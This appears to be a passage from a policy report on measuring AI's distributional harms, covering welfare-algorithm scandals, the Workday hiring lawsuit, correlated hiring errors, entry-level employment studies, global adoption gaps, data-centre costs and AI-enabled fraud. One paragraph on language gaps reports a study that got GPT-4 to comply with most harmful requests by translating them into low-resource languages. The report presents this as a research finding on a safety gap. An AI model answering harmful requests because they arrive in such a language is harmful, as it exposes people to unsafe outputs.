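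The Netherlands corrected its errors more slowly than Australia did. The national ombudsman criticised the office's conduct in 2017, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government at first expected about 26,000 victims and promised each at least €30,000, with more for those who could prove a larger loss. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still making payments in 2025, eleven years after the 300 families lost their allowance.

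Robodebt looks about ten times worse than the Dutch case by number of people affected, but the typical Dutch family lost far more, so the order could change once an auditor multiplies the number of errors by their average cost. An auditor who checked only the Dutch model's error rates would also have missed the repayment rule, which made a wrong flag financially ruinous.

### What a benefits claimant can contest

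Individual appeals did little to stop either scheme, so it matters whether a claimant can challenge the software itself. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied 49 governance documents from 19 US states, including 31 from North Carolina. They found no instrument in effect in North Carolina that gives a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn that an agency used AI, challenge its role, or have an AI-related error corrected.

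The finding describes North Carolina as of 8 September 2026. The evidence for each of the other 18 states is a single report, which is too little to establish what rights exist there. Claimants in North Carolina can still take a refusal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but a claimant who doesn't know that software contributed to the decision has little reason to question it. The state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction states that it creates no enforceable right.

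North Carolina has gone further against misuse. A person whose likeness appears in an AI-generated sexual image can sue for damages and have the image destroyed. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that the state's enacted and proposed rules direct enforcement at offenders, creators and developers, while agencies that deploy AI face only recommendations. One recommendation is that agencies disclose their use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027.

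A 2024 memorandum told federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. Without notice, harm is harder to measure, because people who don't know about the software file fewer complaints about it, and an agency may take the low number of complaints as evidence that the software is accurate. Colorado's new law requires notice from 2027 but may not cover state agencies, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

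### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private employers' decisions are even harder to audit, because the evidence is spread across thousands of companies. Derek Mobley says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that he was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools at issue, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

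The Workday case tests whether anti-discrimination law applies to an employer's supplier. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday may be liable as an "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Workday had suggested this group might number "hundreds of millions", and more than 15,000 have joined. Lin later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants in such cases, according to HR Dive.

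The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data from Workday and others contained no ages. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

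Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing outcomes with and without the tool is the right approach, but this comparison relies on the accounts of people who joined the case after being turned down almost everywhere. They would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the feature harmed other applicants. An audit would need the score, age and outcome for every applicant, including those who got interviews.

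### When many employers share a model

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Reliance on one supplier can make a qualified applicant more likely to be rejected everywhere she applies, even if no employer's error rate rises. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, all ten reject her with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, the probability is 0.2.

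Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. She can expect two wrongful rejections on average, whether the employers share one model or decide independently, and an auditor who checks them one at a time will find the same 20% error rate in both cases. But if a million qualified applicants apply to all ten employers, a shared model that gives each applicant the same result everywhere would exclude 200,000 of them from every job, while independent decisions would most likely exclude nobody. The distributional harm becomes systemic because the total exclusion results from wide deployment of the same model.

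Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called the effect "outcome homogenisation" and proposed measuring it by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. A result of 1 means people fail everywhere as often as chance would predict. The ten employers with a shared model would score almost two million. In experiments on three datasets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

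*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses the records of pymetrics, a supplier whose technology, Mobley's complaint alleges, is incorporated in Workday's tools. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications, and a human was unlikely to consider those further.

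Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. For independent decisions to produce that figure, the positions would have to turn down roughly 72% of their applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues found that, at every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce. They ran the same test on an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and other economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies with no single shared supplier. Those results closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

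The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job, so the shared supplier may not explain the whole contrast. The study also can't show how many rejections were wrongful, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the work. In a re-run of 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, which is somewhat reassuring. But an applicant who chose positions similar to her earlier ones would need about 25 applications to bring her chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

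The same records show how pooled figures can conceal unequal treatment. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which means that a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of the models failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applications. Equal treatment at the failing positions would have meant 11,513 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 more for Asian applicants. The four-fifths test also works badly where refusals are rare. The benefits software that wrongly flags the minority twice as often would pass with a ratio of 0.96, because more than 90% of both groups are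 not flagged.

Even when employers buy from different suppliers, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so better products may not solve the problem.

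Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) traced part of this agreement to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented candidates, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models preferred the rival most of the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increase seems to reflect better judgement, since the models gave more weight to skills and experience. But they also became less favourable to older candidates, of whom 20.1% were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The test used short profiles and fairly small models, so the gap may be a different size in real hiring.

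Exclusion from interviews also differs from unemployment. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer could hire only one person, and applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers shared a model. The applicants the model favoured could choose among many offers, and the employers they declined made offers to others. So a shared model need not reduce the number of people hired. The case against it is stronger when it wrongly ranks the same people last every time, or when there is no fixed number of places, as with a benefit that everyone who qualifies should receive.

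### Human officials make mistakes too

A flawed system may still be better than the officials or recruiters it replaces. Human bias in hiring is well documented, and people made the harshest decisions in the Dutch scandal. An audit should therefore run the old and new processes on the same files and compare the results.

The comparison should include volume as well as error rates. Suppose the agency's caseworkers wrongly accuse 8% of the honest people they investigate, compared with the software's 5%, but can review only 100,000 randomly chosen files a year. They accuse 7,920 innocent people, while the software accuses 49,500. They also catch at most about 1,000 cheats, compared with the software's 8,000. The software harms fewer innocent people per cheat caught, but about six times as many in total. An agency could keep much of the software's advantage by having it select files and letting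 caseworkers decide them, provided they have the time and authority to overrule it.

Human errors are also more scattered than automated ones. In an earlier analysis of Kline's experiment, 21% of companies accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one recruiter rejected unfairly had a reasonable chance with the next. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in the diagnosis of skin conditions from images. Doctors and models both performed unequally across racial groups, but analysis of several models together revealed further racial disparities that were absent from the human diagnoses.

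Software has a clear advantage for auditors because it can repeat its decisions. The researchers who studied pymetrics could put the same 939 people through 495 hiring models, but no recruiter could judge the same applicant that many times without remembering her. Human discrimination may be just as common but harder to prove.

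## How to measure effects on jobs, incomes and countries

When hiring software rejects an applicant, it leaves a record that an auditor can check, but no such record exists for a graduate who finds no vacancy to apply for or a farmer whose language no AI tool handles well. To measure losses like these, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI, or with AI more evenly spread. Much of their disagreement comes from choosing different comparisons.

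### Exposed and unexposed occupations

Labour economists usually start with an exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. In a widely used version by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), a task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores. If a job has 20 tasks, and 8 score 1 and 6 score 0.5, the job scores (8 + 3)/20, or 0.55. The score does not measure whether employers use AI for these tasks.

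Researchers then compare employment in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If employment changes to *a* times its starting level in the high-exposure group and *b* times in the low-exposure group, the shortfall is 1 − *a*/*b*. This removes the effect of anything that changes employment in both groups by the same proportion, such as a general slowdown.

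It does not remove a shock that hits exposed occupations harder, and several such shocks around that time could look like an effect of AI. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners, and recent graduates had lost schooling to lockdowns.

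The formula also gives a shortfall when workers move from the exposed group to the other without losing work. If each group starts with 100 young workers and five make that move, the shortfall is 1 − 95/105, or 9.5%, although all 200 still have jobs.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against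 explanations that would have affected everyone in those occupations.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, though employment grew in every older group. Some of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs may therefore come from young people who would otherwise have gone into exposed ones, so the 19% does not measure how many young people are out of work.

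The gap has widened, but by less than the published headline figures suggest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Both figures came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors now prefer a simpler measure, by which the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

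Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, the opposite of what mass layoffs would cause. Base pay has hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

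To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms that they could follow back to 2018, and adjusted for one factor at a time:

| Adjustment | Employment gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

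Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the measure of their effect comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Adjusting for education halves the gap, but this is hard to interpret. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But AI is also good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

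The pandemic explains some of the fall but probably not all of it. Relative employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop, which took until late 2022, could be a return to normal. The other 17 or so came afterwards, and the decline continued while interest rates were falling.

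A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole, so officials should not apply the 19% to all young Americans. The study describes its results as early indicators and makes no causal claim. AI plausibly accounts for part of the decline in hiring at these firms, but nobody has established how much.

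### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A second method extends a past trend and compares it with what happened. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, used this method in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026). According to Irwin and Brown's summary of the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if growth had followed its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

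The report attributes the gap to people who are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the Stanford result. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. The entry-level share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The 1.5 million figure is weaker evidence about AI than the payroll study because it comes from a trend line, with no comparison group. It is also sensitive to small changes in the trend. If white-collar job growth had slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population, that alone would explain about 700,000 of the missing jobs by 2026. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The figure is best read as the combined effect of AI and everything else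 that has changed since 2019.

### Studies that find little effect

The clearest null result comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and hours had not changed relative to those of similar workers who did not use chatbots, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%.

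Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet. This is compatible with the Stanford study, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even a large change for them would barely affect the total.

Employers give an even more positive account. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* draws on a survey of nearly 1,500 US executives and senior talent leaders in spring 2026. Of those whose firms had at least explored AI, 46% reported more entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported less, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are percentages of employers, not jobs, so a bank that cancels 2,000 graduate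 places counts as much as a shop that takes on one trainee. Executives may also be reluctant to tell a pollster that they are hiring fewer beginners.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) treats the contrast between the American and Danish results as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but these two studies can't establish it, because they differ in much more than the country. The Danish study compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. If employers everywhere stopped recruiting beginners, this comparison would miss it, because users and non-users who already have jobs would look the same. Its data also end in 2024, and national American data for 2022–24 show a gap of only about two points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A fair test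 would compare the hiring of young people in both countries over the same years, including 2025 and 2026.

### The argument that cheap AI narrows skill gaps

Several experiments are more hopeful than the payroll data, because weaker workers gained most from AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, their work scored 18% higher for quality, and the gap between good and poor writers shrank. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Work quality rose 43% among those who had scored below average beforehand and 17% among the rest.

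Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the same pattern in an ordinary workplace when they followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and new staff gained far more than experienced staff. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as one with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

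All of these studies measure people who already have the work. A team of five novices who each handle 10 cases a day and five veterans who each handle 15 completes 125 cases. If an assistant raises each novice to 13, the team can complete 140. If demand stays at 125, the employer can manage with one fewer novice. The gap in output between the remaining novices and the veterans is narrower, but the novice who lost the job isn't counted in any productivity study. The experiments and the payroll data can therefore both be accurate. But if lower costs bring in more customers, the firm may keep all ten workers.

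Newer studies have also found cases where AI widens the gap. Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser over WhatsApp. There was no clear average effect, but stronger businesses performed about 15% better and weaker ones about 8% worse. Unlike a support agent, who gets suggested answers to defined questions, an entrepreneur has to choose what to ask and judge the advice. There was a hint of this in the consultants' experiment too, where those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities.

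AI can also improve people's performance while leaving them with less skill of their own. The United Nations panel describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without, but did worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. The panel concludes that AI may narrow skill gaps within tasks but widen them between firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour.

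### Inequality between countries

The United Nations panel separates five stages: the technology exists, people get access to it, organisations adopt it, it spreads through the economy, and economic outcomes follow. A country can fall behind at any of them. Access is the easiest stage to measure. Bika (2026) reports in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off* that 6.3 billion people are online and about 2 billion are not.

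Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of adoption, defined as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and the newest from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026):

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
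|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between North and South has barely changed, because adoption has grown almost as fast in the South relative to its starting level. The gap in points would also be growing at this stage if the South were on the same path as the North but a year or two behind. The table therefore can't show whether poorer countries are falling behind permanently or following with a delay. Microsoft's figures are also based on its own usage data, adjusted for the devices people use, so they are probably least reliable where people rely on cheap phones.

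In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *The Next Great Divergence* that AI could reverse a long period in which many poorer countries were catching up. In some rich countries two in three people already use AI, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. But nearly 70% of users live in developing countries, because far more people live there. Microsoft's averages for the second quarter of 2026 imply that the Global South has about 79% of the world's working-age population and 68% of AI users.

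Averages for the "Global South" are thus a weak guide to the poorest countries, where adoption may be a third of the Southern figure. Women there face additional barriers. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) reports that women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, and that jobs held by women are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. UNDP also expects large gains, including about two percentage points of extra annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but it fears that countries with skills, computing power and working institutions will get most of the benefit.

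Language limits AI adoption separately from income. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. People there also get weaker protection when they do use AI, because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in such languages than in English, according to the United Nations panel. Yong and colleagues (2023) got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by trying translations in several languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the panel still listed the weakness in July 2026. It added that safeguards may not fit local habits, as with an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

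The countries concerned have little influence over this. The panel cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Neither number measures harm, since joining the discussions does not by itself make a model safer in Hausa, and a national strategy may never be carried out.

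There is almost no evidence about the last stage, economic outcomes, for poorer countries. The panel says studies concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. International Monetary Fund analysis suggests that work in developing economies is less exposed to AI, which would mean fewer lost office jobs but smaller productivity gains.

The World Bank is more optimistic than UNDP. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poor countries don't need frontier models and can benefit from "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work over text messages and basic phones for specific tasks such as medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. But its *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, data, skills and management among the obstacles to turning access into jobs and productivity. The Kenyan experiment also suggests that access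 alone may not be enough, since a cheap tool on a basic messaging app mainly helped businesses that were already doing well.

### Who owns the gains

Owners of chips, data centres and models are well placed to collect the gains from AI because they have few competitors. According to the United Nations panel, ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced chip-making machines, as does TSMC for producing leading chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. Companies outside the industry pay for the lack of competition through the price of AI services.

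Revenue alone is a poor measure of who gains from AI. Leading AI developers' annualised revenue had passed $70 billion by mid-2026, up from about $2 billion in 2023, but they spend heavily on computing. Chip designers have done better so far. Nvidia kept about $73 billion of its $130 billion revenue as profit in its financial year to January 2025.

These profits reach households very unevenly through shares. In the Federal Reserve's figures, the richest tenth of US households own close to nine tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold directly, and the poorer half own about 1%. Workplace pensions, which the figures count separately, spread ownership somewhat more widely. Most people in Malawi own none of these shares, either directly or through a pension.

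Users also benefit from AI in ways that company accounts don't record. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion for 2024 across 82 million users, far more than developers earned from those users. The estimate relies on survey answers, but a comparison that counted only profits would still overstate how concentrated the gains are.

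Firms also differ in how much they benefit. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that large firms in OECD countries are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. The long-run danger is that income shifts from wages to ownership. In one full-automation scenario cited by the United Nations panel, output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. This result comes from a model with extreme assumptions, but a smaller shift could still trouble governments that rely on taxing wages.

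### Electricity, water and air near data centres

Data centres impose some of their costs on neighbours and on other electricity customers. The best-documented regional case is the area served by PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year, and customers cover those payments through their bills. In the July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and the total cost from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion.

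PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without existing and forecast data centres, and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to them. That is about $140 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. The monitor attributed another $7.3 billion to data centres in the next auction and $6.5 billion in the one after that. In New Jersey, typical household bills rose by 17% to 20% in June 2025, when prices from the first auction took effect.

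The monitor's calculation changes demand but holds supply fixed. Supply was tight because old power stations had closed, new ones were waiting years for a connection, and PJM had lowered its estimate of how reliably gas plants run in winter. With more supply, the same data centres would have cost other customers much less, and might even have saved them money. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that US states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases between 2019 and 2024, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

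Effects on water and air are more local, and national totals don't show them. In 2021, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for its Colossus data centre before it held air permits for them. The turbines were near neighbourhoods that already had heavy industrial pollution. The county treated them as temporary equipment, then issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. To measure how much residents' exposure changed, an investigator would need air monitor readings from those neighbourhoods from before and after the turbines started.

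### Which of these harms AI governance could prevent

These are all distributional harms, but weak AI governance did not necessarily cause them. The test is still whether a feasible stronger rule would have reduced the harm, and it is hard to think of an AI rule that would have reduced the loss of entry-level jobs. No law obliges employers to hire graduates, and a duty to announce AI-related layoffs would not cover people who were never hired. A rule that slowed adoption would also delay the productivity gains.

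Tax policy is a more promising candidate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5% after its 2017 reforms. An employer can therefore save tax by automating a job even when the machine is no more productive than the worker. They calculated that a better-balanced system would raise employment by about 4%. This estimate comes from a model and predates generative AI, but Congress could change the tax rules involved.

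Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he puts full employment ahead of cash payments, partly because a tight job market lets workers demand better pay and conditions. Cash would reach people sooner, but it would not give a 23-year-old the experience of a first job. Either policy would work through budgets and employment programmes and would not need an AI statute.

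The same goes for much of the cost of data centres. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities regulator required new large data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This rule protects other customers from paying for unused power lines and would work equally well for a steel mill. In Memphis, the gap was in how the county applied its air-pollution rules.

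The United Nations panel wants national statistical agencies to have better access to developers' usage data, with privacy protections. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had to rely on figures that one developer, Anthropic, chose to publish about how people use Claude. If regulators required comparable data from every large developer, economists could separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or remote work with more confidence. Governments would then have a better basis for deciding how much to spend on people whom AI leaves worse off.

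Weak safeguards in languages with little data are the clearest case of weak AI governance in this group. Developers control the tests and the training, so a rule aimed at them would reach those who can prevent the harm. Such a rule could feasibly require developers to repeat their English safety tests in every language in which they market a model, and to publish the results. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires this. Developers would pay for these tests and might respond by withdrawing from small markets, so a regulator would have to weigh safer answers in Lao, for example, against the chance of having no product in Lao.

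## How to measure harm from criminal and abusive use

Criminals ran frauds, faked sexual images and broke into hospital computers long before generative AI existed, so the quantity to measure is the harm AI adds, which is the losses that occur with AI minus the losses that would have occurred without it. Suppose a fraudster takes $8,000 from a pensioner by cloning her grandson's voice. If she would have hung up on an impostor without the cloned voice, AI added $8,000 of harm. If that impostor would still have got $5,000 from her, AI added $3,000.

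### From reported losses to added harm

Official figures start from the losses that victims report, R. Many victims tell nobody, so an analyst divides R by the share of losses that reach the authorities, s. The result then has to be multiplied by the share of losses that would not have happened without AI, a:

added harm = (R ÷ s) × a

In an invented example, a country records $500 million of impersonation fraud in a year, and the analyst has only rough ranges for the other two factors:

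| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported loss | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Share of losses reported | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Share in which AI made the difference | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Added harm | $63m | $250m | $1,000m |

The high estimate is 16 times the low one, but both factors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Two unrelated errors of that size combine to a factor of about 2.7, which gives a range of roughly $95 million to $670 million.

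The usual shortcut for s is the share of victims who report, which can badly mislead. In England and Wales, victims report fewer than one in seven frauds, according to the national crime survey. But people who lose their savings may report more often than people who lose £30, so the share of money reported could be much higher. Consumers reported about $10 billion of fraud losses to the US Federal Trade Commission for 2023. The FTC estimated that the true total was $23.7 billion if victims had reported nearly all the large losses, and $158.3 billion if large losses went unreported as often as small ones. These totals put s at 42% and 6% respectively.

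The last factor, a, is smaller than the share of crimes in which somebody used AI. If gangs use a chatbot in 60% of their frauds, and one in six of those frauds would have failed without it, then a is 10%.

### Fraud and impersonation

The newest large dataset is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. Victims filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The centre tagged 22,364 of the complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

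The tag means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses victims who never realised that a chatbot was writing to them, a problem the FBI acknowledges. It also probably includes people who bought a fake "AI trading" product from a swindler who may not have used AI to commit the fraud. The published breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, and the report does not explain the difference.

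Fake investments account for $632 million of the AI-tagged losses. "Distress" scams like the call to the pensioner account for just over $5 million, and emails or calls that trick companies into sending money account for about $30 million. One large case can distort a category that small. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

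Older people lose most. The table shows all internet crime reported to the FBI for 2025, with or without AI, where the victim gave an age:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67m | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563m | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7bn | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0bn | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7bn | $29,600 |
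| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7bn | $38,500 |

Losses among people aged 60 and over rose 59% in a year. They suffered 39% of the AI-tagged losses, or $352 million, and 37% of all losses, so the data don't show that fraudsters who use AI target older people more than other fraudsters do.

Current data allow only a very rough estimate of the added harm. The FBI counted $17.7 billion of fraud in 2025. If s is between 6% and 42%, as in the trade commission's data, and a is between 1% and 10%, the added harm is between $0.4 billion and almost $30 billion. The range for a is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured it. Investigators could measure it fairly cheaply by drawing a random sample of closed cases in which police seized the gang's devices, and recording what the gang used AI for.

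Trends in reported losses give some indirect evidence of AI's effect. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and have grown by 21% to 33% a year since. Losses have also diverged between countries with access to the same AI tools. In 2024 they rose 33% in the FBI's data and were almost flat in the figures of UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. In Australia they fell 26%, to A$2.03 billion, in the first full year of a National Anti-Scam Centre that shares reports between banks, telecoms companies and the police. Losses in all three countries may still have been higher than they would have been without AI, but other factors, such as how quickly banks and police act, seem to have mattered more.

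Acting quickly helps recover stolen money. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million, 58% of what the thieves tried to take. In one case, a city government office in Oregon had wired more than $6 million to fraudsters. The receiving bank recognized the account from a case the month before and raised the alarm, so the city's bank could recall the money. But the team handled fewer than one case for every hundred fraud complaints. Many victims also don't know there is anything to report. In another operation, agents contacted 3,780 people who were in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed.

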